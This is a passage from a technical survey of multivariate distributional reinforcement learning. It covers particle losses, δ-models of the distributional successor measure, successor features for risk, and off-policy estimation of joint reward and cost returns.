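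Uniform slicing preserves the property if the one-dimensional loss has it. Sliced Cramér and sliced MMD therefore have the property, while sliced Wasserstein lacks it and collapses in the same way as in the table. Max-slicing can break the property even when the loss has it in every fixed direction, because the search picks the direction with the largest loss on each particular sample, and the average of the largest loss is at least as large as the largest average loss.

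The same test can be applied to the Sinkhorn loss. With a single target point, only one transport plan is possible, so the penalty doesn't change the pull towards the target, which is the same as for the Wasserstein distance. The loss also contains a repulsion term that grows with the penalty. When the penalty is very strong, the repulsion reaches full strength and the loss behaves like an MMD, but with a weak penalty the repulsion vanishes and the particles collapse. A Sinkhorn critic trained on single successors therefore needs a fairly strong penalty.

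Another solution is to build better targets. If the learner has a model of the environment, or can draw several successors from the same state, it can divide the M targets among the successors in proportion to their probabilities. In Haußmann and Kandemir's version, a successor with probability p receives Mp targets, rounded up or down. They found that these target sets lowered the energy distance and the error in the mean for every variant of Debes and Tuytelaars' particle method that they tried. This approach is rarely possible with real-world data, because a robot cannot return to exactly the same state.

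No known loss contracts under every discount matrix with norm below 1, has unbiased gradients from one successor, and can be estimated efficiently in many dimensions. Debes and Tuytelaars leave open whether a distance with all three properties exists.

### Accuracy and scores in experiments

Debes and Tuytelaars tested how much unbiased gradients matter on a chain of states. One action moves the agent forward with probability 0.9 and sends it back to the start with probability 0.1, and the other action swaps these probabilities. Each state has its own reward signal, which is 1 when the agent enters that state. The chain has ten signals, and the critics use 500 particles.

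They trained the particles with each loss, using either single observed successors or targets that mix all successors according to the known transition probabilities, with 25 runs each. They then measured the W₂ distance between the learned particles and simulated returns from the start. With single successors, the Wasserstein-based and max-sliced losses did much worse than those with unbiased gradients, but most of this difference disappeared with mixed targets. Since only the targets changed, this is strong evidence that biased gradients caused the errors.

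The maze tests use Zhang and colleagues' environments, with image observations, a policy that moves at random, and five runs for each of three versions. The learner has no model here, so it can only use single successors. As before, only the losses with unbiased gradients learned accurate distributions. Sliced Cramér and sliced MMD were about as accurate as the older method, ordinary MMD, which fits with the similar amounts of computation they need at these sizes.

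They tested control on six Atari games with decomposed scores and averaged the normalised results over five, leaving out AirRaid because of its unusual score scale. Sliced Cramér and sliced W₂ both did well, even though sliced W₂ has biased gradients and produced poor distributions in the chain and the mazes.

The table above suggests why. Squared W₂ with single successors moves every particle to the mean, and these agents choose actions by the mean. Debes and Tuytelaars likewise found in their diagnostics that critics trained on losses with biased gradients could predict the mean accurately while the rest of the distribution collapsed. A high game score is therefore no evidence that a critic has learned the joint distribution. Using the particles for safety requires comparing them directly with observed returns, because an agent with a collapsed critic can play well even when the critic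 estimates a tail cost of 1.8 and the true figure is 18.

For practical use, they recommend sliced Cramér, which contracts under a shared discount factor and has unbiased gradients. By the same criteria, MMD with the energy distance is just as good at a few hundred particles, and it has no random directions to tune.

### What has been proved about particles

The strongest guarantee, from Wiltzer and colleagues, is for a randomised version of dynamic programming with known transition probabilities. At each update, the program replaces each state's particles with m samples from the updated distribution. It draws each sample by picking a successor at random, picking one of that successor's particles, multiplying it by γ and adding the reward vector. The program doesn't have to search for the best particle positions, and the error is of order 1/√m, with a factor that grows only polynomially with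 d.

A short calculation shows where the rate comes from. For the energy distance with α = 1, replacing a distribution by m independent draws gives an average squared MMD of

E‖X − X′‖ / m,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from that distribution. Take policy A, which has (10, 0) with probability 0.9 and (0, 20) with probability 0.1. Two independent runs are 4.0 apart on average, so 100 particles give a typical MMD of about 0.2. That is the same MMD as estimating the chance of harm at 7% or 13% instead of 10%.

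Each update multiplies the old errors by √γ and adds a new one, so the total error is at most about 1/(1 − √γ) times the error of one update, or 19 times for γ = 0.9 (apart from logarithmic factors for the number of states and updates). The number of signals d affects the MMD bound only through the distance between two return vectors, which grows at most like √d for bounded signals. The bound therefore grows like d^(1/4), and going from one signal to 16 doubles it. Halving the error takes four times as many particles for any d.

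This guarantee applies to MMD, an average measure of accuracy. Because the particles have equal weights, a cloud also cannot represent an event much rarer than 1/M, even if they are perfectly placed.

In sampled learning, the learner moves existing particles by gradient steps instead of drawing new ones. Wiltzer and colleagues have no convergence proof for this method, since the MMD is not convex in the particles' positions. For example, suppose there are two particles and the target puts probability one half on each of −1 and 1. The positions (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both have zero loss, but at their average, (0, 0), the squared energy distance is 1. A convex function could not be higher halfway between two minima. This rules out the standard argument that gradient steps must reach the best arrangement, but it does not prove that learning gets stuck.

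Later work has only partly closed this gap. The 2026 results on slicing show that the exact update contracts and that some losses have unbiased gradients, but training on a non-convex loss can still end in a poor local minimum even with unbiased gradients. In October 2026, Haußmann and Kandemir still described the theory of MMD, Sinkhorn and sliced methods as covering the Bellman operator but not the learned particles. Their critic, which learns the score of the return distribution, has an error bound for a fixed policy. For its particles, the bound includes a term for their distance from the learned distribution. This distance has to be measured after training, so the bound can confirm that a trained result is good but does not guarantee that training will produce one.

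## Predicting outcomes for rewards and costs named after training

All the methods described so far need the reward and cost signals during training. If an operator later decides that one corridor is off limits, the learner has to train again with the new cost. A learner can avoid retraining by predicting where the policy will spend its time, with the rewards and costs specified later. Such predictions date back to 1993, but the early ones gave only an average over trajectories.

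### The successor representation gives means

Peter Dayan's successor representation is the expected discounted time that a fixed policy spends in each state. Multiplying it by 1 − γ turns these times into shares that add up to one:

Ψ(x, s) = (1 − γ) E[1{X₀ = s} + γ1{X₁ = s} + γ²1{X₂ = s} + …].

Here the trajectory starts at X₀ = x, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In a continuous state space, the same object is a probability distribution over states, called the successor measure.

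For any reward function r, the expected return is

V(x) = Σ Ψ(x, s) r(s) / (1 − γ),

where the sum runs over all states s. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describe this separation of dynamics from reward as the theoretical basis for zero-shot evaluation, which means evaluating a policy on a new reward without further training.

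The formula gives only the mean. It cannot show whether a cost is spread evenly over the trajectories or concentrated in a few.

Recent work with this representation is also limited to expected values. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) applies it to problems with cost constraints, but an expected occupancy can only support a limit on expected cost, not one on CVaR. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) shows that a user can choose the weights on reward, cost or sensor signals after collecting the data, again for expected discounted totals. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that choosing a policy by optimising the expected state distribution can cause a significant error when the objective is not linear in that distribution, as with some risk-averse objectives,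 and the agent will run only finitely many trajectories.

There is one sense in which the successor representation contains everything. In *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, Wiltzer and colleagues prove that its values for all starting states determine the transition probabilities. With finitely many states and a transition matrix P,

P = [I − (1 − γ)Ψ⁻¹] / γ,

and anyone who knows P can simulate whole trajectories. In practice the inversion magnifies errors. Take two states that always alternate, with γ = 0.9. The true share of time in the starting state is 0.526. If the estimate is 0.536 from both states, the formula gives a 72% chance of switching at each step instead of 100%.

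### One occupancy per trajectory

Wiltzer and colleagues keep the variation by leaving out the expectation. A single trajectory has the occupancy measure

M(x) = (1 − γ)(δ_X₀ + γδ_X₁ + γ²δ_X₂ + …),

where δ_s is the distribution with all its mass on the state s. M(x) is random because the trajectory is random, and each trajectory gives its own distribution over states. The distributional successor measure is the probability distribution of M(x), so it is a distribution over distributions. Its average is the ordinary successor measure.

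Averaging a reward function over one trajectory's occupancy gives

(1 − γ)[r(X₀) + γr(X₁) + γ²r(X₂) + …] = (1 − γ)Z_R.

For each trajectory, the return is therefore the average reward over M(x), divided by 1 − γ. Applying a cost function to the same M(x) gives the cost of the same trajectory, so the pairs (Z_R, Z_C) from many draws of M(x) follow the joint return distribution. Using independent draws for the reward and the cost would lose the pairing and give the product of the marginals.

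Wiltzer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a T-shaped maze, where the policy walks to the fork and then goes back, right or left with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Suppose γ = 0.9 and both side branches pass through a hazard on the way to a goal. Each step at the goal earns a reward of 1, and each step in the hazard costs 1. With some invented shares of time, the returns are:

| Path | Probability | Share at goal | Share in hazard | (Z_R, Z_C) |
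|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Right | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | (5, 1) |
| Left | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | (2, 6) |
| Average | | 0.317 | 0.25 | (3.17, 2.5) |

The successor representation contains only the last row. It gives an expected cost of 2.5 but doesn't show the one-in-three chance of a cost of 6. With the three separate occupancies, an operator can also choose a new objective later. If that objective is reward minus cost, the three returns are 0, 4 and −4, so the mean is 0.67 and the CVaR for the worst third is −4.

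The occupancies are still specific to one policy and discount factor, and they don't generally show the order of events, such as whether the robot entered the hazard before or after reaching the goal. Late events also get almost no weight, as in any discounted return.

### A Bellman equation without rewards

The random occupancy has its own recursion:

M(x) = (1 − γ)δ_x + γM(X′) in distribution.

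The equation has no reward term. It gives the present state a weight of 1 − γ and the occupancy from the next state X′ onwards the remaining γ.

With finitely many states, M(x) is a vector with one component per state, and the recursion is the vector Bellman equation from the earlier three-state simulation. In a continuous state space, no finite vector can represent M(x).

Wiltzer and colleagues prove that the update still contracts by the factor γ under a Wasserstein distance with two levels. The inner level measures how far mass must move between states to turn one occupancy into another. The outer level measures how far probability must move between occupancies to turn one distribution over occupancies into another, using the inner level as the distance between occupancies. An update puts the same mass at x in both occupancies being compared, so that mass doesn't have to move, and scales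 the rest by γ. If the state space is compact (closed and bounded, in ordinary Euclidean space), repeated exact updates converge to the distributional successor measure from any starting estimate.

The exact answer can be complicated even for tiny problems, so a program has to approximate it. With three states, an equal chance of jumping to each at every step, and γ = 0.5, the possible occupancies form a Sierpiński triangle, a fractal made of ever smaller triangles.

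### Why rewards must be deterministic functions of the state

The identity between occupancy and return fails if the reward in a state is random. Suppose that the hazard in the maze costs 100 with a probability of 1% at each step, instead of costing 1 every time. The expected cost per step is still 1, so a user who uses this expected cost gets a total of 6 for every trajectory on the left branch. But most of these trajectories have no cost and a few have a very large one, and this variation is what matters for rare accidents.

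Knowing the distribution of the random cost does not solve the problem either, because the occupancy may not determine how many separate draws went into the total. Wiltzer and colleagues give an example with four states. One trajectory visits x₀, x₁, x₂, x₂ and another visits x₀, x₂, x₁, x₁, before both end in x₃. At γ ≈ 0.618, where γ = γ² + γ³, the two occupancies are identical. If the reward at x₁ is a standard normal draw and the reward elsewhere is zero, the first trajectory's return includes one draw and has variance γ² ≈ 0.38. The second trajectory's return includes two smaller draws that partly cancel, so its variance is only γ⁴ + γ⁶ ≈ 0.20.

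This cannot happen if no state occurs twice in a trajectory, because the time of each visit can then be calculated from the state's share. Tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition if the state includes the time. Another solution is to record the result of the random event in the state, for example with a flag for "has just collided", so that the cost is again a deterministic function of the state. But someone has to decide before training to record collisions, which limits the costs a user can name later.

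### The δ-model

Wiltzer and colleagues approximate the distributional successor measure with a δ-model, a particle representation whose m equally weighted particles are distributions over states instead of vectors. These particles are called model atoms. Each one is a generative model, a neural network that turns random noise into sample states.

To predict returns, the user samples many states from one atom, averages the reward and the cost over them, and divides both averages by 1 − γ to get one pair (Z_R, Z_C). Repeating this for all m atoms gives m pairs, each with weight 1/m, which one can use like any other particle cloud. Sampling adds some noise. With 1,000 states from an atom whose hazard share is 0.6, the estimated cost of 6 has a standard error of about 0.15.

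Training follows the reward-free Bellman equation. In its simplest form, one update works like this:

1. Observe a step from x to x′.
2. For each atom θⱼ at x′, form the target (1 − γ)δ_x + γθⱼ(x′). To sample from this target, return x with probability 1 − γ and otherwise a state from θⱼ(x′).
3. Draw states from the m atoms at x and from the m targets.
4. Change the atoms at x to reduce the distance between the two sets of distributions.

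In step 2, the program keeps the same index j for all the states it samples from one target, so those states describe one kind of future. If it chose a new j for every state, all the targets would be copies of the average occupancy.

Step 4 uses an MMD at two levels. A state kernel measures the similarity of two states and gives an MMD between two atoms. A model kernel then turns this distance into a similarity between atoms:

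k(θ, θ′) = 1 / √(1 + MMD²(θ, θ′)/σ²),

where σ sets the scale. Identical atoms have a similarity of 1, atoms a distance σ apart 0.71, and atoms 3σ apart 0.32. The loss is the squared MMD between the set of predicted atoms and the set of targets, computed with this second kernel. It takes a lot of computation. With 51 atoms and 32 sampled states from each, comparing predictions with targets takes 2.7 million kernel evaluations for a single starting state.

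Wiltzer and colleagues found two additions crucial for stable training. One is to use several observed steps in each target. With one-step targets and γ = 0.95, 95% of the target's mass comes from the learner's own estimates, so the learning signal is weak. An n-step target uses the first n observed states directly and bootstraps only from the state after them, which reduces the share from estimates to γⁿ. In tests with n from 1 to 10, accuracy improved until about n = 5, where that share is 77%. With γ = 0.99, reaching the same share would take about 25 steps.

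The other addition is adaptive kernels, because the distributions keep changing during training and a fixed kernel may no longer distinguish them well. A second network transforms the states before the state kernel compares them. Training adjusts this network to maximize the loss and the atoms to minimize it. The network is invertible, so it cannot map two different states to the same point. The scale σ² is the median squared distance between atoms. Replacing the adaptive state kernel with a fixed one nearly doubled the error of the predicted return distributions.

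Training the δ-model has not been proven to converge. The contraction result covers exact updates in Wasserstein distance, but the δ-model uses neural networks to minimise an MMD with changing kernels. The theory for earlier particle methods likewise covers the exact operator but not the learned particles.

### Tests on wind and a pendulum

The first test environment is Windy Gridworld, a square area in which random wind pushes a moving point towards the corner of whichever quadrant it is in. Wiltzer and colleagues trained a δ-model with four atoms on data from a policy that moves at random, and the atoms learned clearly different futures. They also trained an ensemble of γ-models, which are generative models of the average occupancy. Its members all learned nearly the same distribution, close to the ordinary successor measure. This is expected, because differences within such an ensemble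 reflect uncertainty about the average, whereas the δ-model's atoms differ because of chance in the environment and the policy.

The second environment is a pendulum, with 51 atoms and γ = 0.95. After training, the researchers named four reward functions, three of which imitate constraints that someone might add later, such as an obstacle below the horizon or a limit on the direction of rotation. They compared the predicted return distributions with simulated ones by Cramér distance, for the δ-model and three baselines:

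- **Model rollouts:** a network learns to predict the next state, and the program simulates whole trajectories with it.
- **γ-model ensemble:** each of the separately trained models predicts one mean return, and these means form the predicted distribution.
- **Mean only:** all the probability sits on the true mean return, taken from simulation.

The δ-model was substantially more accurate than all three baselines, as shown on a logarithmic plot without printed values. The ensemble did about as well as the true mean. The rollouts did worst because small errors in each predicted step accumulated along the trajectory, although they are the only baseline that could in principle give the right distribution. The rollout network had the same architecture as the δ-model, which makes the comparison fair, but a stronger dynamics model might have done better.

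The researchers also tested risk predictions in Windy Gridworld. They trained δ-models for two policies, then ranked the policies on two new reward functions by mean return and by CVaR over the worst 40% of returns. All the rankings matched those from simulation. On one reward function, the policy with the better mean had the worse CVaR, so a method that predicts only means could not have ranked the policies correctly by both criteria.

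This is good evidence that the approach works on small problems, but 40% is a very wide tail. With four atoms, that tail consists of the worst atom and 60% of the next worst, and the model cannot represent any event with a probability between 0 and 25%. Even with 51 atoms, the resolution is only about 2%. Increasing the number of atoms from 5 to 51 improved accuracy on the pendulum. The tests used one reward function at a time, so they did not measure accuracy for the joint distribution of a reward and a cost, although it follows from the same identity.

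### A finite list of features

The problem becomes simpler if the user can say in advance what kinds of things rewards and costs may depend on. Let φ(s) be a vector of features of the state, such as speed, power use and distance to people. If r(s) = w·φ(s) for some weight vector w, the return is w·F, where

F = φ(X₀) + γφ(X₁) + γ²φ(X₂) + …

The expectation of F is called the policy's successor features. The joint distribution of F is more useful, because it gives the joint distribution of any reward and cost that are weighted sums of the features. F is a return vector, so the categorical and particle methods from earlier sections can learn its distribution, with d equal to the number of features.

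However, a cost named after training may not be a weighted sum of the chosen features. If the best weighted sum misses the true cost by at most ε in every state, the error in the discounted total is at most ε/(1 − γ). An error of 0.01 per step can therefore grow to 1 when γ = 0.99. Smooth features describe a small hazard with sharp edges poorly.

Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, use features to account for risk on new tasks. Their criterion is the entropic utility of the return G,

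U(G) = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)] ≈ E[G] + (β/2) Var(G),

where a negative β penalises variable returns. For a new weight vector w, the variance is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of F. Their tabular version learns Σ with a Bellman equation, so it includes the dependence between features.

Their version for neural networks drops this dependence. Estimating covariances on top of estimated means is unreliable with networks, and a joint histogram over many features would be too large. They therefore use the C51 algorithm to learn a separate histogram for each feature. For policies A and B from the earlier example, which have the same marginals, the results with β = −0.1 and a net return of reward minus cost would be:

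| Estimate of the utility | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.68 | 4.06 |
| Mean and variance, with covariance | 2.95 | 4.95 |
| Mean and variance, separate histograms | 4.75 | 4.75 |

Separate histograms cannot distinguish the two policies. Including the covariance ranks them correctly but still makes A look much too safe, because the variance does not capture how bad A's rare loss is. Gimelfarb and colleagues note that CVaR would be difficult to add to their framework, since it depends on percentiles and has no similar expansion.

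Their experiments show that rough estimates of risk can still be useful. In a grid of four rooms with 128 successive tasks and occasional traps, the tabular agent collected less reward than a risk-neutral one. However, its failures became rarer over time, while the risk-neutral agent's became slightly more common. They then trained a simulated robot arm on four targets and tested it on eight others. Regions around some targets gave random penalties, and most of these regions were centred on test targets. The version with separate histograms failed considerably less often than the risk-neutral version, so the variance of individual features was enough to reveal the danger in this case.

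*Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does learn a joint distribution of F, but uses it to choose actions. Its method, DiSPO, trains a diffusion model (a generative model that turns noise into samples in many small steps) on the outcomes that can follow each state in a fixed dataset. A second model predicts which action leads to a given outcome. Given a new reward, DiSPO estimates w by linear regression, looks for the outcome with the highest w·F among those that are likely enough under the data, and takes the matching action.

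DiSPO assumes deterministic dynamics, so different outcomes reflect different choices and the agent can pick the best one. With random dynamics, the best outcome may be due to luck. Suppose one action returns 10 in one run out of five and −20 otherwise, while another always returns 8. If the lucky outcome is common enough in the data, DiSPO will target the return of 10 and choose the action whose mean return is −14. The distribution also mixes all the behaviour in the dataset, so it does not describe the risk of the policy the agent follows.

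The method did well on its intended problems, with the highest average return on five of six datasets in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. On one medium-sized maze, for example, it scored 631, against 418 for the best alternative. It did worse on forward hopping, scoring 566 against 982 for a method that learns a model of the dynamics. The maze data include some action noise, so the method tolerates a degree of randomness, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it on tail risk.

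### Flow models of occupancy and of returns

Since 2025, much of the work on predicting future states has used flow matching, which trains a network to give a velocity at every point, so that random noise moving along these velocities ends up distributed like the data. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) combined flow matching with bootstrapping to learn the successor measure. Earlier generative models struggled to predict more than 20 to 50 steps ahead, and the new method was accurate at horizons more than five times as long. One variant, TD²-CFM, moves noise only part of the way along the old model's flow and uses the old model's velocity at that point as the bootstrapped target, which reduces the variance of the gradients.

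These models have longer horizons than the δ-model's tests, but they describe only the average occupancy. As *BeJEPA* (2026) explains, the successor measure is the distribution of the state at one random future time, where each step is γ times as likely as the one before. Two samples from the model therefore behave like states from two independent trajectories. In the T-shaped maze, a perfect model would return a hazard state 25% of the time, but even a million samples would not show that the hazard states come mostly from one third of the trajectories.

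Several later methods improve on this approach without changing what it predicts. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) adds an inferred intention as an input, which can distinguish different behaviours in a dataset but not lucky from unlucky outcomes of the same behaviour. It uses the sampled states to estimate an average reward. *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting* (2026) generates each sample in a single pass through the network, whereas a flow model needs many steps to compute its training targets and value estimates. *Geometric Time Score Estimators* (2026) estimates the density of the average occupancy. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) builds on the flow models of Farebrother and colleagues.

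Other flow models do keep the variation between trajectories, but they need the reward during training. *Value Flows* (2025) learns the full distribution of a single return this way, and *Path-Coupled Bellman Flows for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses flows for return distributions. The approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Reward and cost can come after training | Variation between trajectories |
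|---|---|---|
| Successor representation or successor features | yes | no, only the average |
| Flow models of occupancy | yes | no, only the average |
| Flow models of returns | no | yes, for the reward used in training |
| Separate histogram for each feature | yes, if linear in the features | for each feature alone |
| Joint distribution of features for one policy | yes, if linear in the features | yes |
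| DiSPO | yes, if linear in the features | yes, but for the dataset's mixed behaviour |
| δ-model | yes, if a deterministic function of the state | yes, limited by the number of atoms |

A flow model could in principle serve the same purpose as the δ-model if it had a second random input that stayed fixed for all states sampled from one trajectory and represented that trajectory, including its chance events. The atom's index plays this role in the δ-model. Training would then have to compare whole occupancies, as the two-level MMD does, instead of single states. None of these flow models of occupancy is trained this way.

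## Estimating joint returns from logged data

Off-policy evaluation estimates the outcomes of one policy from a log of decisions made by another. For example, a hospital may want to use records of past treatment decisions to predict the benefits, side effects and costs of a new treatment rule before adopting it. The behaviour policy β produced the log, and the target policy π is the one to evaluate. The log is a list of transitions, each with a state x, an action a, a reward vector r and a next state x′.

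### What the log must contain

The methods in this section rely on three assumptions:

- **Overlap:** in every relevant state, β sometimes takes each action that π might take.
- **No hidden confounding:** the log includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and its outcome.
- **Markov property:** the usual assumption of a Markov decision process, which here lets a method combine steps from different trajectories.

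Suppose a robot can take a long route or a short cut. β always takes the long route, which always gives the return vector (8, 0), while π takes the short cut in 10% of runs. Rewards lie between 0 and 10 and costs between 0 and 20. The log fits all of these possibilities equally well:

| Every short cut gives (Z_R, Z_C) | Mean cost of π | 10% CVaR of cost | 10% CVaR of net return |
|---|---|---|---|
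| (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| (10, 20) | 2 | 20 | −10 |
| (0, 20) | 2 | 20 | −20 |

The mean cost must lie between 0 and 2, but the CVaR of cost can be anywhere from 0 to 20. More data from β would not narrow either range. Missing overlap widens the range for the CVaR more than the range for the mean, because a small share of unobserved runs can make up the whole tail.

Weak overlap causes a milder version of the problem. If β takes the short cut once in 1,000 runs, a log of 10,000 runs contains about ten short cuts, and each gets a weight of 0.1/0.001 = 100. If a tenth of short cuts end in an accident, the chance that all ten are harmless is 35%.

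Hidden confounding can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose a shortcut is harmless on a dry floor but causes an accident 20% of the time on a wet one, and the floor is wet half the time. If a human operator allowed the shortcut only on dry floors, and whether the floor was wet isn't recorded, the log will contain no shortcut accidents. A policy that takes the shortcut whether or not the floor is wet would have an accident on 10% of its shortcuts.

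Even when all three assumptions hold, reweighting whole trajectories gives estimates whose variance grows exponentially with the number of steps, as Wu, Uehara and Sun (2023) point out in *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees*. The weight of a trajectory is the product of the ratios π/β over all its actions, so 20 actions that are each twice as likely under π give a weight of about a million. Methods that use the Bellman equation avoid these products because each update involves only one step.

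### Fitted likelihood estimation

The method of Wu and colleagues, fitted likelihood estimation (FLE), turns the problem into a series of ordinary model-fitting tasks. For discounted returns it works like this:

1. Start with any model f₀ that gives a distribution of return vectors for each state and action.
2. For each logged transition (x, a, r, x′), draw an action a′ from π at x′. Then draw a return vector y from the current model at (x′, a′), and set z = r + γy.
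3. Fit a new model to the resulting examples by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model f that maximises the sum of log f(z | x, a).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then average the final model over starting states and π's first actions.

The reward vector and next state come from the same transition, and y is a complete vector, so the targets keep the dependence between reward and cost. FLE also needs no importance weights, because it draws a′ from π. It still needs overlap, because the model can be accurate at (x′, a′) only if the log has enough examples of that action.

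With a single reward and a Gaussian model of fixed variance, step 3 becomes least squares and FLE reduces to fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method for estimating mean returns.

For tasks with a fixed number of steps H, Wu and colleagues measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They prove that

total variation error ≤ √C × (ζ₁ + … + ζ_H).

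ζ_h is the root-mean-square error of the model fit at step h, measured on the logged states and actions. C is the largest factor by which the mean squared error can grow when measured on the states and actions that π visits instead. C is at most the largest ratio between how often π visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the log.

If that ratio is 100, there are ten steps, and every fit has an error of 0.001, the bound is 10 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.1. The estimated probability of any event, including a joint event such as success with harm, is then within 0.1 of the truth. This is informative for an event with a probability of one half, but useless for a harm that occurs in 1% of runs. For costs between 0 and K, the error in CVaR_α is at most K/α times the total variation error. With K = 20, a total variation error of 0.01 can therefore change a 10% CVaR by up to 2.

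The discounted version has a weaker guarantee, in Wasserstein distance. Multiplying returns by γ brings two separate points closer together but does not make them overlap, so the Bellman update does not shrink total variation distance. For W₁, the error falls roughly as 1/√n with n transitions, but the bound also contains the factor (1 − γ)^(−5/2), which grows about 316-fold when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

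Both guarantees depend on the maximum-likelihood step succeeding. An approximate maximum is enough if the fitted model is close to its target distribution, but this isn't guaranteed with neural networks. Likelihood on held-out data can show which of two models fits better, but not how far the better one is from the target distribution.

To prove that the fits succeed, Wu and colleagues also assume Bellman completeness, which means that the allowed set of models contains the Bellman update of every distribution in the set. For example, if each state has two possible successors, updating a mixture of ten Gaussians can give a mixture of twenty. A set limited to mixtures of ten would then violate the condition.

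The experiments use a "combination lock", in which the agent must take the one correct action at every step. A single mistake moves it permanently to a bad chain of states, and it receives a reward only at the end. π takes a random action one time in seven, and the logged actions are uniformly random. These are the approximate total variation errors for returns from the first step, averaged over five runs:

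| Task | Categorical | Quantile | FLE, Gaussian mixture | FLE, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, 20 steps | 0.071 | 0.603 | 0.039 | 0.292 |
| Two rewards, 10 steps | 0.483 | not applicable | 0.438 | 0.357 |

In the task with one reward, the true distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, which favours the Gaussian model. With two rewards, the successful outcomes lie on a ring, which a few Gaussians cannot represent well. The diffusion model reproduced the ring and had the lowest error, but an error of 0.357 means that the estimated probability of some set of outcomes is off by about 36 percentage points. Because the logged actions are uniformly random, these tests have good overlap and do not show how FLE performs when overlap is weak.

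### Rewards with very many dimensions

Some outcomes have far more components than a few rewards and costs. Lee and Kosorok (2024), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with High Dimensional Reward*, mention brain imaging, where the reward at each step could be a three-dimensional map of activity. They allow rewards in any separable Banach space, a broad class that includes many function spaces. They prove that the Bellman update still shrinks the largest W₁ distance by the factor γ, so infinitely many dimensions do not in themselves prevent convergence.

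A program still needs finitely many numbers, so Lee and Kosorok approximate the returns in two steps. The first replaces any return outside a large bounded region of radius r with the nearest point in that region. If returns larger than r contribute at most ε to the average size E‖Z‖, this replacement changes the average of any function with slope at most 1 by no more than 2ε. The second step compresses each return to k numbers from which a program can approximately reconstruct it. If the return is a function, these could be its values at k points.

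The theorem guarantees that, for any desired accuracy, some finite k is enough, but it doesn't give the required k or a general method for finding the compression. The approximation can also remove rare harms. A harm of size 100 with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.01 to E‖Z‖, so with ε = 0.01 the first step can shrink it to the size of an ordinary cost.

Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from data. It then applies the Bellman update by drawing samples and assigning them to the cells of a regular grid. The tests use two rewards, 15 × 15 states, two actions and a grid of 41 × 41 points. With five components, the same spacing would require about 116 million points, so in practice the number of components k has to be very small.

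With known dynamics, Lee and Kosorok compared the estimated distributions for four policies with 10,000 simulated returns per policy. After 20 updates, the max-sliced W₁ distances were between 0.12 and 0.21, the largest being about a sixth of the grid spacing. The plots show that the program still recovered the distributions well when it had to learn the dynamics, given enough data. But it used separate networks for the two state variables, which would lose any dependence between them that remains given the current state and action.

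In the last test, the program chose among 200 policies to maximise

median(Z₁) + 20 × P(Z₂ > 5).

The chosen policy's true utility was near the 95th percentile of the candidates. This utility depends on each component separately, so the test does not show that the joint distribution helped.

### Minimising the Bellman residual

FLE keeps the previous model fixed while fitting the next one. Another approach is to search directly for an estimate that satisfies the Bellman equation by minimising the Bellman residual, which is the distance between the estimate and its own update.

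Hong, Qi and Wong (2025), in *Distributional Off-policy Evaluation with Bellman Residual Minimization*, use the energy distance to estimate the joint return distribution from logged data. Their finite-sample error bound requires the set of models to contain the true return distribution (realizability), but does not require Bellman completeness. Realizability is easier to satisfy because adding models to the set can break completeness but never realizability. A multi-step version of their method improves the bound when the true distribution is not in the set.

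They also average the distance over states and actions instead of taking the largest value, which is hard to estimate from data. This is a drawback for safety because a state with a weight of one in a thousand has little effect on the average, even if all the serious accidents happen there.

*A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, gives general principles for extending fitted Q-evaluation to return distributions. It also derives several new methods and analyzes their convergence.

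Qi, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the joint distribution of several discounted rewards with a Wasserstein-based method. Their error bound, in a modified Wasserstein metric, depends on the number of trajectories and the number of decisions in each. The method therefore suits data such as medical records, which may contain few patients but many decisions per patient.

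### KE-DRL: representing the joint distribution as a function

Mohammadi and colleagues also minimise a Bellman residual, but represent the joint distribution by its kernel mean embedding. Their method is called KE-DRL, for kernel embedding distributional reinforcement learning. For a return vector Z and a kernel k, the embedding is the function

μ(y) = E k(Z, y),

the average similarity between a random return and the point y. For suitable kernels, this function determines the whole joint distribution, and the distance between two embeddings is the MMD.

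Mohammadi and colleagues use kernels from the Matérn family. One member of the family is

k(y, y′) = (1 + √3 D/ℓ) exp(−√3 D/ℓ),

where D is the distance between y and y′, and ℓ sets the scale. Take ℓ = 10 and the earlier policies A and B, which have the same marginals. At (10, 20), a success with harm, the embedding is 0.174 for A and 0.222 for B. The embeddings differ, so they do reflect how reward and cost are paired. But the values are not probabilities: this outcome has probability 0 under A and 0.1 under B.

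KE-DRL estimates the embedding as follows:

1. **Choose grid points.** The user picks return vectors z₁, …, z_m and writes the embedding at each state and action as Σᵢ ωᵢ(x, a) k(zᵢ, ·).
2. **Let the coefficients vary smoothly.** A second kernel, which compares state-action pairs, expresses every ωᵢ(x, a) through a single matrix B. This lets the estimate use data from similar states and actions.
3. **Estimate the policy ratios.** The program estimates π(a′ | x′)/β(a′ | x′) for the logged next actions, without having to know β.
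4. **Build the Bellman side.** For a given (x, a), it averages over logged transitions, giving more weight to those from similar states and actions and to next actions that π favours. Each transition moves the grid point zᵢ to r + γzᵢ.
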